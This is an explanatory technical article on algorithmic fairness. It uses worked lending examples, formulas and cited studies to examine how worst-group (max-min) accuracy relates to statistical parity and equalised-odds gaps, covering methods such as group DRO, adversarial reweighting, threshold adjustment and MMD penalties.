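# Does raising worst-group accuracy improve statistical parity or equalised odds?

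## The three measures and what each one counts

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. A lender, for example, might use one to separate applicants who will probably repay from those who probably won't. A classifier can work well for the population as a whole and badly for some group within it, and researchers measure this in two broad ways. One is to measure performance on the group for which the classifier does worst, usually as worst-group accuracy. The aim of raising this figure is called Rawlsian or max-min fairness. The other is to measure how much the groups differ, either in the decisions they receive (statistical parity) or in the errors the classifier makes on them (equalised odds).

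Whether raising worst-group accuracy also narrows the gaps measured by statistical parity and equalised odds matters to anyone who has to choose a model. A bank might pick the model with the best accuracy for its worst-served customers and then have to explain its approval rates to a regulator who compares them by race. A hospital may care most that no group of patients gets poor diagnoses, and still want to know whether missed cases are concentrated in one group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete demographic data, reports that targeting worst-case performance does not necessarily improve parity, but that in some studies better worst-case performance also improved equalised odds. Both statements can be true because the measures count different things.

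### From counts to rates

Suppose the lender's classifier predicts repayment, so that a positive prediction means a loan. Every applicant then falls into one of four boxes, depending on what the classifier predicts and what the applicant would really do. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Here it is for 200 invented applicants from two groups, where a group is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex or race. (In real lending nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The example assumes that the lender somehow knows.)

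| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan (true positive) | 54 | 18 |
| Would repay, gets no loan (false negative) | 6 | 12 |
| Would default, gets the loan (false positive) | 8 | 7 |
| Would default, gets no loan (true negative) | 32 | 63 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, meaning they would repay the loan. It is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these good borrowers who get the loan, which is 54 of 60 in group A (90%) and 18 of 30 in group B (60%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad borrowers who get it, which is 8 of 40 in group A (20%) and 7 of 70 in group B (10%). Accuracy is the share of applicants the classifier labels correctly, which is 86% in group A and 81% in group B. The selection rate is the share of applicants who get a loan,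 whether or not they would repay it, which is 62% in group A and 25% in group B.

Accuracy and the selection rate both follow from the other three numbers. Writing $p_g$ for the base rate of group $g$:

$$\text{Acc}_g = p_g\,\text{TPR}_g + (1-p_g)(1-\text{FPR}_g)$$

$$\text{Sel}_g = p_g\,\text{TPR}_g + (1-p_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

The base rate appears in both lines, and it is a fact about the applicants that no retraining of the model will change.

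Some studies replace accuracy with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Most classifiers give each person a score and accept everyone above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as that threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so pure guessing gives 0.5. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) uses AUC because a trivial classifier can't easily do well on it. A trivial classifier can do well on accuracy, since a lender who turned down all of group B would be right 70% of the time. But AUC summarises the scores across every threshold, while the statistical parity and equalised odds gaps depend on the one threshold the lender uses, so a model's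 AUC in each group doesn't determine either gap.

### One level, two differences

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum over groups:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g = \min(86\%,\,81\%) = 81\%$$

Max-min fairness aims to make this number as large as possible. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) states the goal in this form, using accuracy to stand for what people get out of the model. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) instead minimises the highest group error, which is 19% here. The two goals are the same when error means the share of wrong decisions.

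The statistical parity gap (or demographic parity gap) is the largest difference in selection rate between any two groups:

$$\text{SP gap} = \max_{g,h} |\text{Sel}_g - \text{Sel}_h| = |62\% - 25\%| = 37 \text{ points}$$

Statistical parity does not depend on the true labels. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as satisfying parity when its prediction is statistically independent of the protected attribute. The paper describes this as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 25 to 62, or about 40%. When few people get the loan, a gap of a few percentage points can be a large relative difference, so it matters whether a study reports the gap or the ratio.

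The equalised odds gap makes a similar comparison separately for people who would repay and people who would default, and takes the larger result:

$$\text{EO gap} = \max\left(\max_{g,h}|\text{TPR}_g - \text{TPR}_h|,\ \max_{g,h}|\text{FPR}_g - \text{FPR}_h|\right) = \max(30,\,10) = 30 \text{ points}$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true label is known. They wanted a replacement for parity, which they thought had two flaws. A lender could satisfy parity by choosing group A's borrowers carefully and group B's at random, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the example, a lender who made no mistakes would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which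 gives a parity gap of 30 points and an equalised odds gap of zero.

Hardt and colleagues also write that equalised odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups. This holds among people with the same true label, but not for overall accuracy. If group B had the same rates as group A (90% and 20%), the equalised odds gap would be zero, but B's accuracy would still be 83%, compared with A's 86%, because B contains more defaulters and the classifier is slightly less accurate for defaulters.

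Because the equalised odds gap is the larger of two differences, a few cases can determine it in a small sample. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, gives an example with 18 cases in three groups, where the parity gap is 0.25 and the equalised odds gap is 1.0, the largest possible. The second figure rests on three cases. One group has a single actual negative, which the classifier gets right, and another has two, which it gets wrong. When comparing equalised odds gaps across models, it is therefore worth checking how many people each rate is based on.

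Worst-group accuracy measures a level, whereas the two gaps measure differences between groups. If a lender refuses everybody, both gaps fall to zero because every rate is zero in both groups, but worst-group accuracy drops from 81% to 40%. Max-min fairness, by contrast, permits inequalities, as Lahoti and colleagues point out. Group A's accuracy could rise to 99% while group B's stayed at 81%, and worst-group accuracy would not change.

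Worst-group accuracy limits how much two groups' accuracies can differ. No group's accuracy can exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 100% minus the worst-group accuracy, an inequality that *Alpha and Prejudice* sets out next to the max-min objective. In the example, the limit is 19 points and the actual accuracy gap is 5. But the accuracy gap is neither the parity gap nor the equalised odds gap, and approval rates in the example differ by 37 points. This can happen because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. Group A's 14 mistakes are mostly loans to people who default, while group B's 19 are mostly refusals of people who would have repaid.

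### Two meanings of "worst group"

Papers that report worst-group accuracy differ in which groups they take the minimum over, and this is a major source of confusion about the term.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared models on eight tabular data sets. They crossed two binary attributes from each, usually race and sex, to get four groups, each of which includes people with both true labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also used four "groups" on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the classifier has to tell blond hair from dark. They crossed gender with true hair colour to get blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women. Such a combination of attribute and true label is better called a cell.

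The difference is large in practice. On CelebA, a standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimise average loss reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in its worst cell. Blond men supplied only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Neither accuracy figure covers men as a whole or women as a whole, the groups Gardner and colleagues would compare to find the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues wanted to stop models from relying on accidental correlations, so their attributes do not always describe people. In another of their data sets, the cells combine a type of bird with the background behind it.

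Accuracy within a cell is a quantity that has already appeared under another name. Among people who would repay, the classifier is right exactly when it grants the loan, so accuracy in that cell is the group's true positive rate. Among people who would default, it is one minus the false positive rate. Worst-cell accuracy is therefore

$$\text{WCA} = \min_g \min(\text{TPR}_g,\ 1-\text{FPR}_g) = \min(90\%,\,80\%,\,60\%,\,90\%) = 60\%$$

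The four cell accuracies are the same rates that go into the equalised odds gap. A group's accuracy is the weighted average of its two cell accuracies, with weights set by the group's base rate, so it can hide a low one. Group B's accuracy is 81%, even though 12 of its 30 good borrowers are refused loans. Since a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest part, worst-cell accuracy never exceeds worst-group accuracy. A minimum accuracy guaranteed for every cell therefore also holds for every group, but the reverse isn't true.

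Worst-group accuracy and worst-cell accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lender withdraws eight loans from group B, five from people who would default and three from people who would repay. Group B's accuracy rises from 81% to 83%, and worst-group accuracy rises with it. But the group's true positive rate falls from 60% to 50%, and so does worst-cell accuracy. Researchers could therefore correctly report the same change as either progress or a setback for the worst group, depending on which measure they use.

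Authors who invoke Rawls also differ over whether to measure groups or cells. Lahoti and colleagues define max-min fairness over protected groups. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) uses cells, defining a "Rawls classifier" that minimises the highest error over every pairing of label and group. Diana and colleagues mainly use overall group error, but extend their method to limit false positives or false negatives alone. They warn that a lender can reduce the worst false positive rate to zero by predicting negative for everyone. Using the minimum accuracy over all cells prevents this, because the same lender would have zero accuracy among good borrowers.

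### Why "Rawlsian", and a rival use of the word

The label comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities should work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, this means a society should choose the economic system that leaves its least advantaged class better off than any other feasible system would, within the limits of equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies the principle to machine learning by treating predictive accuracy as a resource to be allocated, so the least advantaged are the group with the highest expected loss. Rawls meant the people with the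 lowest income, and it is open to dispute whether his argument still holds under the new definition.

Rawls also wrote about equality of opportunity, and some researchers are referring to that part of his work. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) proves that equalised odds is a form of Rawlsian equality of opportunity, assuming that people with the same true label are equally deserving in terms of effort. If everyone is assumed to be equally deserving, the same construction gives statistical parity. On this reading, all three measures can arguably be called Rawlsian.

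A third usage is easier to mistake for max-min. In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute to Rawlsian fairness the aim of improving the position of the least advantaged group, but the formula they give for it minimises the variance of the groups' average utilities $U_g$, where utility is whatever benefit people get from the model's decisions. Side by side, the two goals are:

$$\text{max-min:}\quad \max_\theta\, \min_g U_g(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{minimum variance:}\quad \min_\theta\, \text{Var}_g\, U_g(\theta)$$

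Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The formula on the right aims for equal utility across groups. If utility is accuracy, a lender who tossed a coin for each applicant would be right about half the time in both groups, so the variance would be zero. The formula would therefore rank the coin above the classifier in the table, which has accuracies of 86% and 81%. Max-min fairness would prefer the classifier because its worst-group accuracy is higher. The survey defends the formula on the grounds that once utilities are equal, any further gain for the worst-off group would benefit all the others equally. That may be true, but the formula doesn't reward such a gain, and elsewhere the survey describes Rawlsian methods as following the max-min principle.

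This slip of notation matters in practice because real training runs can end up close to the coin toss. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) also take Rawlsian fairness to mean less disparity in group utility. They tested seven methods on law school records, treating each 0-or-1 label as a number to predict and scoring the squared error. One method, which concentrates training on the examples with the highest losses, ended up predicting roughly 0.5 for everyone. It was the most equal model in the comparison, with zero variance in its errors and a difference of only 0.0014 between its groups' average errors, against 0.0733 for ordinary training, which minimises average loss over all examples. But its worst group had an error of 0.2498, compared with 0.1975 under ordinary training, and it ranked fifth of the seven on the max-min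 criterion.

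## How worst-group methods and parity methods train a model

Ordinary training scores each prediction with a loss, which is lower when the model gives the true label a higher probability. It then changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all examples. A group that supplies 5% of the examples has only 5% of the weight in that average, so the average can stay low even if the model predicts badly for that group. Worst-group methods change how much each example counts. Most parity methods keep the average and add a constraint or penalty on the difference between groups, though one leaves training unchanged and adjusts the model's decisions afterwards.

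### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest loss of any group instead of the average. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of group $g$ under a model with parameters $\theta$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss. The right-hand side is easier to train with, since the weights can shift gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which jumped to the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable.

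Training alternates between the weights and the model. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, write the weight update as

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\gamma L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\gamma L_h}}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how fast the weights move. The model then takes a step that lowers the newly weighted loss.

Suppose the lender's two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 (group A) and 0.6 (group B), with $\gamma = 1$. Multiplying A's weight by $e^{0.4}$ and B's by $e^{0.6}$ gives 0.746 and 0.911, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose also that the model has a single parameter, and raising it increases A's loss at a rate of 1.1 and reduces B's at a rate of 1.0. With equal weights, the slope of the weighted loss is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.05$, so training would lower the parameter,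 which helps A. With the new weights, the slope is $0.45 \times 1.1 - 0.55 \times 1.0 = -0.055$, so training raises the parameter, which helps B. With a step size of 0.1, A's loss rises to about 0.406 and B's falls to about 0.595. B still has the higher loss, so its weight grows again in the next round. If the losses stayed at 0.4 and 0.6, B's weight would reach 88% after ten rounds.

Abernethy and colleagues also give a simpler version, which draws each new training example from whichever group currently has the highest loss. They acknowledge that, in both versions, if one group is hard to predict under every available model, training will focus on that group alone. To address this, they propose mixing some data from the whole population into each group.

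Group DRO needs group labels during training but not when the model makes decisions. It also needs some training losses to stay above zero, because it uses them to set the group weights, and a large neural network can fit every training example perfectly. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-cell accuracy with both group DRO and ordinary training. Adding a strong penalty on large parameters raised group DRO's worst-cell accuracy to 86.7%.

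Recent variants keep the weight update but change the loss it uses. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each group's training loss with the worst loss over distributions close to that group's data, because a group's sample may be small or out of date.

### Training without group labels

US creditors generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, as Lahoti and colleagues note, so a lender may have no group labels to train with. The DRO method of Hashimoto and colleagues needs no labels. It minimises the highest loss that any reweighting of the training data can produce within a set distance of the original, measured by the chi-squared divergence. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, a distance of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ includes the reweighting that keeps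 only that group. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on every group's loss, regardless of who is in each group.

Searching over all those reweightings sounds impractical, but the worst-case loss equals a simpler expression:

$$\min_\eta \left\{ C \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\right]} + \eta \right\}, \qquad C = \sqrt{2(1/\alpha - 1)^2 + 1}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Examples with losses below the cutoff $\eta$ contribute nothing, and the others contribute the square of their excess over $\eta$. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, so training weights each example above the cutoff in proportion to $\ell - \eta$. With a cutoff of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 get weights proportional to 0, 0.2 and 1.

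The high-loss examples may not belong to any disadvantaged group. The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loose when a group that does well on average has a few members with very high losses, because training then focuses on those members. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that the "least advantaged" may turn out to be mostly misclassified cases. Hashimoto and colleagues, who tested their method on text autocompletion, call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions for this reason. Other researchers have since tested it on such data, and the warning applies to their results.

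Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), from Lahoti and colleagues, tries to find groups of errors that have something in common. It trains two models in turn. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary takes each person's features and true label, but not their group, and produces a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. With $n$ training examples, the weight of example $i$ is

$$w_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_{j} f_j}$$

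Training adjusts the adversary to maximise the weighted loss and the learner to minimise it. If the adversary's outputs for four applicants are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 added to each weight keeps every example in training, and dividing by the sum of the outputs stops the adversary from raising all the weights without limit.

ARL sets an example's weight from its features and label, whereas DRO without group labels sets it directly from the loss. Lahoti and colleagues use a linear adversary to set the ARL weights, so it can raise the weights of, say, people on low incomes who repay their loans, but it can't easily single out one odd case. A more flexible adversary could, but it might fit outliers.

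ARL can only help a group whose members differ from others in their features or labels. To test for such differences, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race from features and labels. It was right 90% of the time on Adult, a set of US census income records, and 94% on law school records, but only 61% on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. The first two figures may overstate how well the model identifies race, because high accuracy is easier when most people belong to one group. On Adult, the adversary also gave high weights to the 23% of people with high incomes, including those the learner already classified correctly. ARL therefore partly compensates for a rare label, whatever group people belong to.

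### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

The threshold optimisation of Hardt and colleagues starts from a trained model. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, which is a point on that group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their two points. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so the method considers only the points that all groups can reach and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

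The lender from the earlier example shows how this works even without scores. Group A has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, and group B has 60% and 10%. The lender can equalise these rates with the fewest mistakes overall by cancelling 31.5% of group A's approvals at random and approving 4.1% of group B's refused applicants at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 61.6% and a false positive rate of 13.7%. The equalised odds gap falls from 30 points to zero, but accuracy falls from 86% to 71.5% in group A and from 81% to 78.9% in group B. A lender with scores could usually do better by moving thresholds instead of changing decisions at random.

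Hardt and colleagues show that a limit remains even with scores, because the best ROC curve available under equalised odds is the lowest of the groups' curves at each point. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) adds that the result is often worse than the weakest group's performance. Hardt and colleagues present the limit as an incentive, since a lender who wants more accurate decisions has to build a better predictor for the group it serves worst. Their method also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when making a decision.

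### Constraints and penalties during training

Agarwal and colleagues instead limit the gap during training. Their reductions approach looks for the classifier with the lowest error whose gap stays below a chosen limit. It does this by solving a series of ordinary training problems in which some decisions are penalised more than others.

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and the lender wants statistical parity. If group A's approval rate is above the overall rate, the algorithm adds to the loss for approving anyone in A and subtracts from the loss for approving anyone in B. It then trains a new classifier on these losses, measures the approval rates again and adjusts the amounts. With groups of equal size, the amounts added and subtracted are equal, say 0.2. Refusing an applicant from A who will repay with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $p$, while approving them has an expected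 loss of $(1-p) + 0.2$, so approval has the lower expected loss when $p$ exceeds 60%. For group B the cutoff is 40%. The classifier can apply these different cutoffs only if its inputs include the group or features that reveal it.

For equalised odds, the algorithm sets a separate penalty for each combination of group and true label. It updates the penalties by multiplication, much as group DRO updates its weights, but the updates depend on differences between rates instead of the size of losses. The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

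MinDiff, from Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{Loss} = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \cdot \text{MMD}\big(\text{scores in group 0},\ \text{scores in group 1} \,\big|\, Y = 0\big)$$

The condition $Y=0$ restricts the penalty to people whose true label is negative. Prost and colleagues had in mind systems where a positive prediction harms someone, such as flagging a comment as abusive, and these are the people who should not receive one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs across groups. With the similarity function and settings Prost and colleagues used, identical scores have a similarity of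 1, and scores 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.37. If everyone in one group scores 0.2 and everyone in the other scores 0.3, the MMD is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.37 = 1.26$. If the two sets of scores are identical, the MMD is zero.

The penalty uses scores because a false positive rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so the rate itself gives no useful gradient for training. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. On Adult, raising $\lambda$ with an earlier penalty based on correlation cut the gap in false positive rates to 0.02 but reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65. The MMD version got the gap below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 0.83. Both penalties cover only the false positive half of equalised odds. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) covers both halves by comparing groups separately within each true label. It applies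 the penalty to logits, the raw outputs that a model converts into probabilities.

### What each objective leaves out

A group's loss is an average over its members, so a max-min objective over groups has no term for the number of people who get a loan or the kind of mistake the model makes. In the lender's example, the model makes 19 mistakes on group B. The table below changes only the kind of mistake, keeping that total and group A's results fixed.

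| Good borrowers refused in B | Defaulters approved in B | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 81% | 30 points | 37 points |
| 7 | 12 | 81% | 13 points | 27 points |
| 19 | 0 | 81% | 53 points | 51 points |

The three classifiers have the same worst-group accuracy. In practice, training uses a smooth loss that also depends on the model's confidence, so the loss might differ slightly between them, but not because of the gaps.

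Group DRO over cells, as Sagawa and colleagues use it, differs in placing refused borrowers and approved defaulters in separate cells. Worst-cell accuracy in the three rows is 60%, 77% and 37%, so the second row, which also has the smallest gaps, does best under this objective. The objective still has no term for selection rates, and it lowers the highest of the four losses without comparing one group's rate with another's.

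A gap penalty, by contrast, doesn't measure how accurate the model is for either group. The MMD penalty is zero if every harmless commenter in both groups scores 0.1, and it is also zero if they all score 0.9 and the system flags every one of them. Refusing every loan also closes both gaps. Only the ordinary loss or error used alongside the penalty rules out such solutions, and it is an average over everyone. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, a 10-point fall in its accuracy lowers average accuracy by only one point, so training may reduce the gap by making the model less accurate for group B.

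### Why mislabelled examples attract weight

A model that has learned the right pattern will have a high loss on a mislabelled example. If it gives the true answer a probability of 95% but the recorded label is the opposite, the usual logarithmic loss is about 3.0. For a correctly labelled person from a poorly served group, whose true label the model gives a probability of 40%, the loss is about 0.9. Label-free DRO with a cutoff of 0.5 gives the mislabelled example six times the weight of the correctly labelled one. As the model improves, its loss on the mislabelled example rises, so further training doesn't solve the problem.

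Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly flipping labels in the Adult training data and measuring AUC for women on clean test data. Label-free DRO, set to protect any group larger than 20% of the population, performed about as well as ARL until more than 20% of labels were wrong, and then dropped sharply. ARL got worse too, but less so, presumably because examples with randomly flipped labels share no features that a linear adversary could use to find them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) uses the same idea as a general remedy, limiting the adversary to simple rules so that it can't pick out scattered errors.

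Knowing the groups doesn't remove the problem, because noise can raise the loss of a whole group. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) ran a small simulation with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The noisy group's loss always stayed highest, so group DRO ended up training only on that group and not on the small one. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) flipped labels across all of Waterbirds, the data set of birds on different backgrounds. With 30% of labels wrong, group DRO's worst-cell accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, possibly because the cells depend on the label. A flipped label can therefore also put a photograph in the wrong cell, and the smallest cell has only 56 training photographs.

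*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that giving extra weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving it to random ones, even when some labels were wrong. It trained sets of models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, with 10% or 20% of the labels flipped. The paper attributes the result to losses varying erratically during training on mislabelled examples but staying consistently high on under-represented ones. But the experiment did not measure worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the Waterbirds result.

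A more direct solution is to stop giving examples more weight because their loss is high. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights examples by how much training on them would help on a separate set with reliable labels and known groups. Worst-group accuracy barely fell when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong, and mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero. However, someone has to collect and check the reliable set. For group DRO itself, *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and Diakonikolas, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group loss under arbitrary label noise, but only for a single-neuron model.

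## What a higher worst-group accuracy implies for the two gaps

A max-min objective contains no term for either gap, but it could still limit them indirectly, because a model that makes few mistakes on any group has little room to treat the groups differently. How much room remains can be calculated, and it differs considerably between equalised odds and statistical parity.

Results below with a named source are published, and the rest are derived here from the definitions. They all concern rates in a single dataset, so a limit computed from training accuracy is of little use if the model is less accurate on new applicants.

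### Equalised odds: a limit from cells and a weaker one from groups

Suppose no cell has an error rate above $e$. Every group's true positive rate is then between $1-e$ and 1, and every group's false positive rate is between 0 and $e$. Two numbers in an interval of length $e$ can't differ by more than $e$, so

$$\text{EO gap} \le e = 1 - \text{WCA}$$

On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-cell accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%, which lowered the largest possible odds gap between men and women from 58.9 points to 13.3.

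The actual gap need not fall when the limit does. If every cell has an accuracy of 60%, the odds gap is zero. If both of group A's cells then rise to 100% and both of group B's to 70%, worst-cell accuracy rises by ten points, but the odds gap grows from zero to 30 points. The gap is certain to narrow only if the new worst-cell error is smaller than the old gap. The lender in the opening example has an odds gap of 30 points and a worst-cell accuracy of 60%, so any new model with a worst-cell accuracy above 70% is sure to narrow the gap.

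Now suppose the lender knows only that no group has an error rate above $e$. Like its accuracy, a group's error is a weighted average over its two cells, and Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, write it as:

$$\text{Err}_g = p_g\,\text{FNR}_g + (1-p_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

Here FNR is the false negative rate, or one minus the true positive rate. Neither term can be larger than the total, so $\text{FNR}_g \le e/p_g$ and $\text{FPR}_g \le e/(1-p_g)$. If $m$ is the smallest share that either label has in any group, every cell's error is at most $e/m$, and the first result gives

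$$\text{EO gap} \le \frac{e}{m}$$

Dividing by $m$ makes the limit much looser. Take two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, so that $m = 0.2$. A worst-group accuracy of 85% allows an odds gap of up to 75 points. The gap would be that large if a lender made no mistakes in group A, approved no defaulters in group B and refused three quarters of B's good borrowers. At a worst-group accuracy of 80%, the limit is 100 points, the largest gap possible, because the lender could refuse everyone in group B and still be right about 80% of them.

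Real data can be even less favourable. In the version of Adult that Zhao and colleagues use, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Group accuracy alone would guarantee an odds gap under 10 points only if it reached about 98.9% for both sexes.

The implication doesn't run the other way, since an odds gap of zero is compatible with very low accuracy. But a small odds gap does keep the groups' accuracies close together. Zhao and colleagues prove that two groups' error rates differ by at most the base-rate difference times the sum of the overall false negative and false positive rates, plus twice the odds gap. When the odds gap is exactly zero, the difference in error is

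$$|\text{Err}_A - \text{Err}_B| = |p_A - p_B| \times |\text{FPR} - \text{FNR}|$$

In the opening example, giving group B the same false positive and false negative rates as group A left their accuracies three points apart. This difference equals the 30-point difference in base rates multiplied by the 10-point difference between the two error rates.

### Statistical parity and the base-rate difference

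A lender who makes no mistakes has an odds gap of zero but a parity gap equal to the base-rate difference, as in the opening example. Zhao and Gordon (2019) extend this to imperfect classifiers with a short proof in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

They start by comparing a group's selection rate with its base rate. Every false positive raises the selection rate above the base rate, and every false negative lowers it. In the opening example, group A has 8 false positives and 6 false negatives, so its selection rate is 62% against a base rate of 60%. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the selection rate, but they add up in the error. The selection rate therefore can't be further from the base rate than the error rate:

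$$|\text{Sel}_g - p_g| \le \text{Err}_g$$

The next step goes from one group's base rate to the other's by way of the two selection rates. The direct distance can't be longer than the detour:

$$|p_A - p_B| \le |p_A - \text{Sel}_A| + |\text{Sel}_A - \text{Sel}_B| + |\text{Sel}_B - p_B| \le \text{Err}_A + \text{SP gap} + \text{Err}_B$$

Under exact parity the middle term is zero, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates, and at least one group's error rate is at least half that difference. With base rates of 50% and 20%, one group must have an error rate of at least 15%, so worst-group accuracy can be at most 85%.

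That limit is attainable. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will repay and approves 35% of each group. For every 100 applicants in each group, the lender has to refuse 15 good borrowers in group A and approve 15 applicants who will default in group B. Both groups have an accuracy of 85% and the parity gap is zero, but the odds gap is 30 points, because 70% of group A's good borrowers get a loan, compared with all of group B's.

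Zhao and Gordon also state the result for approximate parity, by moving the errors to the other side:

$$\text{SP gap} \ge |p_A - p_B| - (\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B)$$

The same detour, taken between the selection rates by way of the base rates, gives an upper limit. If no group's error is above $e$, then

$$|p_A - p_B| - 2e \;\le\; \text{SP gap} \;\le\; |p_A - p_B| + 2e$$

With more than two groups, the lower limit applies to the pair whose base rates are furthest apart. For two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, the table shows what worst-group accuracy guarantees about each gap. For each figure in the table, there is a classifier that attains it.

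| Worst-group accuracy of at least | Largest odds gap | Smallest parity gap | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 points | 0 points | 70 points |
| 85% | 75 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| 90% | 50 points | 10 points | 50 points |
| 95% | 25 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| 99% | 5 points | 28 points | 32 points |

As worst-group accuracy approaches 100%, the odds gap has to approach zero and the parity gap has to approach 30 points. A lender can therefore expect its parity gap to fall eventually if it starts above 30 points, and to rise if it starts below. But at the accuracies most models reach, the table shows that both gaps can still take a wide range of values.

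A minimum accuracy for every cell limits the gaps more tightly. If every cell in this example has an accuracy of at least 90%, the odds gap is small, but the parity gap must be between 17 and 37 points, so statistical parity is impossible.

On real data, worst-group accuracy can often rise some way before it conflicts with parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports base-rate differences of 19.9 points between men and women on Adult, 13.2 between Black and white defendants on COMPAS, and 8.6 between white and non-white respondents in census income records from California. Under exact parity, some group's error must therefore be at least 10%, 6.6% and 4.3% respectively. A model whose worst-group error is already above the minimum for its dataset could in principle reach parity without raising that error.

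Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on Adult comes close to this. They trained a network to predict income while making it hard for a second network to predict each person's sex from the first one's internal features. Without this extra objective, the parity gap was 18.9 points. The paper reports the sum and difference of the group errors, which imply an error of 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, so men are the worse-served group by accuracy. With a moderate weight on the extra objective, the parity gap fell to 3.2 points and men's error rose only to about 20.1%. The largest weight they tried reduced the gap to 2.8 points and raised men's error to 23.6%.

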